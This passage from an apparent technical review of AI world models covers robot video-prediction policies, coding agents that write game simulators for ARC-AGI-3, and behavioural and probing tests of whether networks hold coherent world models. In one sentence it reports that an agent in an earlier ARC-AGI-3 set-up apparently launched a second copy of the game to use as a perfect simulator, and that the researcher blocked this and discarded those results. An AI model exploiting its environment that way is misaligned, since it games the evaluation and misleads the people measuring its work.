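Here o is the current camera image, l is the instruction, v is a series of future frames and a is a series of actions. The robot predicts the frames and then picks actions that fit them. It doesn't compare the results of different actions, so this is not planning in the sense used for MuZero. The predicted frames depend only on o and l, which the robot already has, so they add computation but no new information. A network that had learned enough in training might do just as well without them.

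Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast-WAM* with a 6-billion-parameter network built on a video generator. Fast-WAM learns to predict future frames and actions together, but the part that chooses actions has no access to the future frames. When the robot acts, the network processes the current image once and generates no video. They compared it with two versions that do generate future frames and one that never learned to predict video. All four used the same basic design and demonstrations. RoboTwin tests two-armed robots on 50 simulated tasks, and LIBERO has 40 simulated tasks.

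| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no imagined frames | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Frames and actions generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Frames first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its next 32 actions, while the version that generated frames first took 810. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than skipping it at decision time, especially on a real robot folding towels, where the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. But π0.5, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions, folded towels best, after learning from a lot of other robot data. Video prediction therefore seems a good way to make up for limited robot data, though not the only one.

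The gap between the two versions on RoboTwin also varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. In the standard scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 90% of trials, against 50% for the version that imagined frames first. That version was better at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 89% of trials against Fast-WAM's 77%. Without the stapler-pressing task and one in which the robot puts a can in a basket, it would have been about one percentage point ahead of Fast-WAM overall. The results support the claim that imagining frames makes little difference on average, but it may matter for particular tasks.

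In contrast to the earlier Fast-WAM results, *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM generalised worse than versions that imagine the future, especially with few demonstrations or in situations unlike the training data. The paper proposes a compromise called LAWA, which predicts a compact code for the intended movement without generating frames. LAWA matched a version that generates video and actions together, with 42.9% less delay.

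*Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes a similar compromise, ForeWAM, which forms an internal forecast in one pass and never turns it into video. On the same graphics chip, ForeWAM took 89 milliseconds to choose its actions and Fast-WAM took 556. The paper also reports that Fast-WAM succeeded in 51.5% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a test of robustness, compared with 97.6% on LIBERO. Both papers promote competing methods, which is an incentive to look for Fast-WAM's weaknesses, but the drop on LIBERO-Plus suggests that the original tests were too close to the training data to settle the question.

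Imagining the future may therefore matter little when a robot has seen many similar situations, and more when it hasn't. But a learned model is likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, as He and colleagues found for MuZero.

### Coded models in unfamiliar games

The coded models discussed so far mostly describe small games whose rules someone had written down. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test, because an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid and a set of actions without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it uses, compared with people playing for the first time. Experimenting uses up actions, so a simulator that lets the agent test ideas without acting in the game should be valuable.

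In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent write a Python model of each game as it played. The agent replayed its past actions in the program and checked that every resulting frame matched the real one exactly. It also had a tool that carried out a plan one action at a time and stopped as soon as the game differed from the prediction. These checks test the model on the agent's own play, which Aguilar Martín's random tests did not test adequately. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.3% with GPT-5.4.

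In an earlier set-up, one agent apparently started a second copy of the game, which it could have used as a perfect simulator. Rodionov blocked this and discarded the results from that set-up.

These scores don't show how much the Python model contributed, so Rodionov ran a second study. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent. The first had to describe the game only in written notes. The second also had to maintain a program, the third received regular prompts to simplify it, and the fourth had to check it against past frames as well. The scores, out of 100, were:

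| Language model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Simplified | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program did not help by itself, and with GPT-5.5 the agents that kept only notes did better. The checked program performed best every time, but it used two to three times as many tokens as the notes, weighted by price. A stronger language model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the form of the world model.

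Some of the gaps could also be due to luck, because each agent played each game only once. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the agent with the checked program scored 4.8 on a game where the simplified version scored 100. That one game lowered the checked-program agent's average by almost four points, more than its lead over the agent with notes.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with notes and the agent with the checked program both completed all 183 levels. The agent with notes scored 96.0 and used 10,111 actions, while the agent with the checked program scored 98.8 and used 7,758. The human baseline was 17,135 actions. At a lower effort setting, only the agent with the checked program completed every level.

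So an explicit program isn't necessary for a near-perfect score on these games, although a checked program saves actions. The agents with notes could also write and run short Python programs, so this isn't a comparison between code and no code. We also can't tell from a high score what form of world model the language model uses internally. Rodionov cautions that the public games are easier than the private ones, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on the public games, since both models came out after them.

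The results extend coded models to games whose rules the agent has to discover. But these games are small and closed, with exact frames and one action at a time. A robot's camera would not give exactly the same image twice, so a program that models the robot's surroundings would need a looser test, which could let small errors pass.

### Holding the data and the planner fixed

None of these experiments compares video-like, latent-state and symbolic models given the same experience and planner. Rodionov's changes how an agent must write down what it has learned, and the others vary one part of a system within a single form. Dong and colleagues' test with Montezuma's Revenge used the same planner throughout, but it included no video-like or latent-state model, and the planner got equally far with every learned model.

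A shared planner could favour one form. Tree search suits a program with a short list of possible actions, while the search used with V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel needs a measure of distance to the goal. Researchers would also have to decide whether to allow each model the same number of predictions or the same amount of time. A time limit would give a fast model such as LeWorldModel a large advantage over one that generates video.

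## Testing whether a system has one coherent model

An agent can make good decisions using separate rules that happen to cover the tasks it meets. To find out whether it has a single consistent model instead, researchers can test whether it treats two histories alike whenever they lead to the same situation. These tests use only a system's behaviour, so they apply to every form of world model.

### Two routes to one state

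*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* takes this idea from automata theory, the study of machines that move between a finite number of states. Suppose an action in the key-and-door room is legal only if it would do something, so the agent can't step into a wall or use a key it isn't holding. Each state then allows some sequences of actions, called continuations, and rules out others. Two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. If the description of the environment has no redundant states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem also guarantees that when two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one history but not the other.

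Suppose the agent stands on the key's square and faces the door, with two empty squares in between. "Pick up, left" and "left, pick up" both leave the agent on that square, holding the key and facing left. If a model accepts a route to the door after one of these histories, it should accept the same route after the other.

"Pick up, forward" and "forward" lead to different states. Both put the agent on the same square, facing the same way, but it has the key only in the first case. In both states, the only legal next actions are turning left, turning right or stepping forward. The difference appears one step later, because "forward, use key" is legal only with the key.

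A test that checks only the next action would miss this. The paper gives an extreme example, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which play continues until all seven columns are full. A program that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of states.

The paper therefore proposes two metrics based on longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every action in the sequence a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. For a pair of histories, let M be the shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. Let W be the shortest continuations that the true rules allow after the first history but not after the second.

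- Sequence compression uses pairs that lead to the same state. W is then empty, so a pair scores 1 if M is empty too and 0 otherwise.
- Sequence distinction uses pairs that lead to different states. Precision is the share of M that the true rules also allow only after the first history. Recall is the share of W that the model accepts only after the first history.

A model that ignores the key would accept the same continuations after "pick up, forward" and "forward", so its recall on that pair would be 0.

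### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained three transformers on taxi routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first was trained on shortest routes, the second on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and the third on random walks. All three predicted legal turns almost perfectly, and 97% of the routes the first transformer produced were the shortest possible.

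| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random walks was unaffected at that rate, and 74% of its routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns. That share was 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. Shortest routes never show a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, which probably explains much of the difference between the two networks.

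They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. This map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

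### What the taxi network had learned

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activations and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting patterns, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

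They then edited the network's activations to represent the taxi at another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. When they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases. So the network uses its representation of the taxi's position to choose turns. It also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. Without the compass, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

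The evidence for the streets is a little weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets. A separate probe found the correct next intersection 89% of the time. The network's map is good, but perhaps not quite "highly faithful", as the researchers call it.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns because it sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on this map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The pattern for a different intersection can then become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. Only 0.1% of training positions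 met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test used to draw the map.

Their strongest evidence against the compression metric comes from pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore result from a difficult continuation, even when the network represents two histories as leading to the same state.

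Strengthening the correct position signal throughout a ride raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so many of the failures remained. In the other two networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only a small share of intersections, 13% in the one trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with altered street lengths. The original conclusion seems right for those two networks and wrong for the third, although all three failed behavioural tests.

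A network that makes fewer illegal turns doesn't necessarily have a better map of the streets either. A narrower network trained on random walks took an illegal turn on about 3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the original, but it did slightly worse on the tests of whether it represented the streets and used its position.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the taxi study, tested how a trained network generalises when it learns something new. They call their method an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the data. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read activations.

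In the key-and-door room, the test would work roughly as follows. A researcher labels every state red or blue at random, fine-tunes the network on the labels for 100 histories, and has it label other histories. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings. Since "pick up, left" and "left, pick up" lead to the same state, a network that generalises from the state should give them the same colour every time, even if it has to guess which colour. It should often give different colours to histories that lead to different states. A separate score measures each tendency, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

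On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training didn't improve either score. The researchers also fine-tuned a different kind of network, Mamba, to output the board. It often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks tend to group together boards with the same legal next moves. In the room, such a network would treat an agent with the key like one without it until the agent reached the door.

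For the physics experiment, they simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The network received no masses or velocities, so it had to infer anything it needed from the motion. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The correct law is

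F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the search instead produced F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other sets gave four other formulas. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

One possible objection is that a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the force depends on. The researchers partly addressed this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its force law was wrong too.

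### Does failed transfer mean a missing model?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from its training data that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

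Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and, like GameNGen's developers, added noise to the past inputs in training. They then varied how many past positions the network was given. Two are enough for Newton's method, because three successive positions give the acceleration, as with the falling key. A network given only the last two therefore has to work out the acceleration, and so the force, to predict the third. Probes could read the force from such a network almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but they read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 past positions, probes could read the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did, and it predicted future positions better than the network given only two.

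The same kind of network can therefore learn either description, and the one closer to Newton's isn't the better predictor. An ellipse is a coherent model of a single orbit. A network that fails to recover a force law doesn't generalise in Newton's terms, but it could still have a consistent model in other terms.

The original systems had many different masses, but all the orbits in this follow-up share one central mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would pass it.

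The taxi network also groups intersections with the same legal moves, but it still represents nearly every intersection separately. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the full state. A network fine-tuned on a small dataset may rely on the coarse groups because they are easier to use.

Vafa and colleagues could reply that people fine-tune these networks for new tasks, so what matters is whether fine-tuning makes use of the state. In their Othello experiments, networks with better scores also learned new tasks better, such as judging which player has more discs. This result is a good reason to use the test, but the test measures how readily a network uses the state, not whether the network represents it.

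### Exploring first, then facing a changed task

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol for testing agents that learn about an environment by exploring it. The agent explores without reward for as long as it chooses, and can reset the environment to its starting state. It is told what type of test to expect, but not the details. The protocol then gives it a task in the same environment or an altered version, and scores only its behaviour in that task.

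AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a sequence of partly hidden frames and picks the missing part of the last one from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing.
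- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without using resets.

In the key-and-door room, the lock might stop needing a key in the second task. An agent that had only memorised a route to the door would always pick up the key first, so it would never detect the change.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People scored higher on all three task types and came close to the maximum, while the models often failed. But the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so it would be 1 even if only 5 of 20 people solved the problem. Each model had a single attempt, so the gap between a typical person and a model is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

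People and models also explored differently. People reset every environment at least once and then tended to repeat much of what they had done before, which works like a controlled experiment. For example, someone might walk to the door again without the key. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Models also often kept to the rules they had learned even when the test contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown resets caused people's better scores.

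Newer models may do much better. The agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol to complete every public ARC-AGI-3 level also had to discover unfamiliar rules. But ARC-AGI-3 rewards finishing levels efficiently, and an agent could do that without being able to notice a rule change.

Small games are well suited to these tests because a program defines the rules, so researchers can compute the right answer to any question about a game. Changing a rule takes a few lines of code, and people can learn a new game in minutes, which makes human comparisons practical. But the games leave out continuous motion, friction, camera noise and large numbers of objects, which are most of what makes the physical world hard to model. AutumnBench worlds have at most five types of object, and the language models received the grid as text. This setup suits systems that write rules in code much better than systems that learn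 from video.

WorldTest also scores the whole agent. A video generator or latent-state model can't be tested until someone adds a way to explore and a planner, and either addition could cause a low score.

### Two encodings, one behaviour

Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, even a perfect score on every behavioural test can't reveal a model's form. One agent could represent the key-and-door room with four variables, for position, heading, key and door. Another could number the 300 reachable states and look up each result in a table. More generally, take any model with transition function f, and let c be a reversible code that renames its states. A second model can use the renamed states with the transition function

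f̃(x, a) = c( f( c⁻¹(x), a ) )

If the second model also decodes x before producing an observation, its predictions match the first model's for every series of actions. The two models would therefore get identical compression, distinction and AutumnBench scores. Vafa and colleagues consider their probe's insensitivity to equivalent representations an advantage, but it is a limitation for someone trying to find out which form a system uses.

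How quickly a system adapts to a change can be indirect evidence of whether it has one coherent model. Suppose "left" and "right" swap meanings. A programmer would have to change two lines of the program from the earlier section, but 600 entries in the table. A system that adapts after seeing two or three turns probably doesn't store each case separately. It might still use a table, along with a procedure that copies a change to every similar entry, so researchers would have to examine its internals to be sure.

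### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would train a video model, a latent-state model and a symbolic model on the same recorded episodes from one environment, with the same amount of compute. Symbolic systems usually receive objects and their properties while the others receive images, so researchers should run the comparison twice, once giving every model images and once giving every model the environment's true state. They should also report how much training each system had beforehand, including the training of any language model that writes its code.

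After training, the researchers would change a rule and give every system the same few examples of the new behaviour. They should report at least four separate scores:

- Prediction: how often the model gives the right next state, including for actions that the recordings seldom contain.
- Persistence: whether the door is still in the right state after a long absence.
- Planning: how often a shared planner reaches the goal with this model, compared with the same planner using the true rules.
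- Editing: whether changing one fact, such as whether the agent has the key, changes the predictions that depend on it and leaves the others alone.

Probes and interventions would run alongside these tests. They could show, for example, whether a model that fails the planning test no longer represents the key, or still represents it but doesn't use that information.

The stable-worldmodel platform from Maes and colleagues already provides part of this, including shared datasets, environments and planners. A planner needs only one function from a world model, which scores a proposed series of actions, so in principle a program or a video generator could supply it too. Researchers can change colours, sizes and shapes in an environment, as well as physical properties such as mass, friction and gravity.

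In its first results, on the task of moving a cube with a robot arm, DINO-WM succeeded in 86% of trials and LeWorldModel in 72%. A policy that just imitated the recordings, with no world model, succeeded in 84%, so a planning score needs a baseline of this kind. Giving every method the same data can also put some of them at a disadvantage. TD-MPC2 normally collects its own experience, but here it had to learn from fixed recordings, and it succeeded in only 4% of trials.

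In a separate test with the T-shaped block, LeWorldModel and PLDM each succeeded in 51% of trials under normal conditions. When the researchers changed the background colour, both fell to 6%, although the colour has no effect on how the block moves. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would work, since successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors. This supports scoring prediction and planning separately.

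The platform doesn't yet compare different forms of world model. Its world-model baselines all predict latent states, and none is a video generator or a program written by a language model. The main robustness results cover changes in appearance, size and shape, not changes to the rules.
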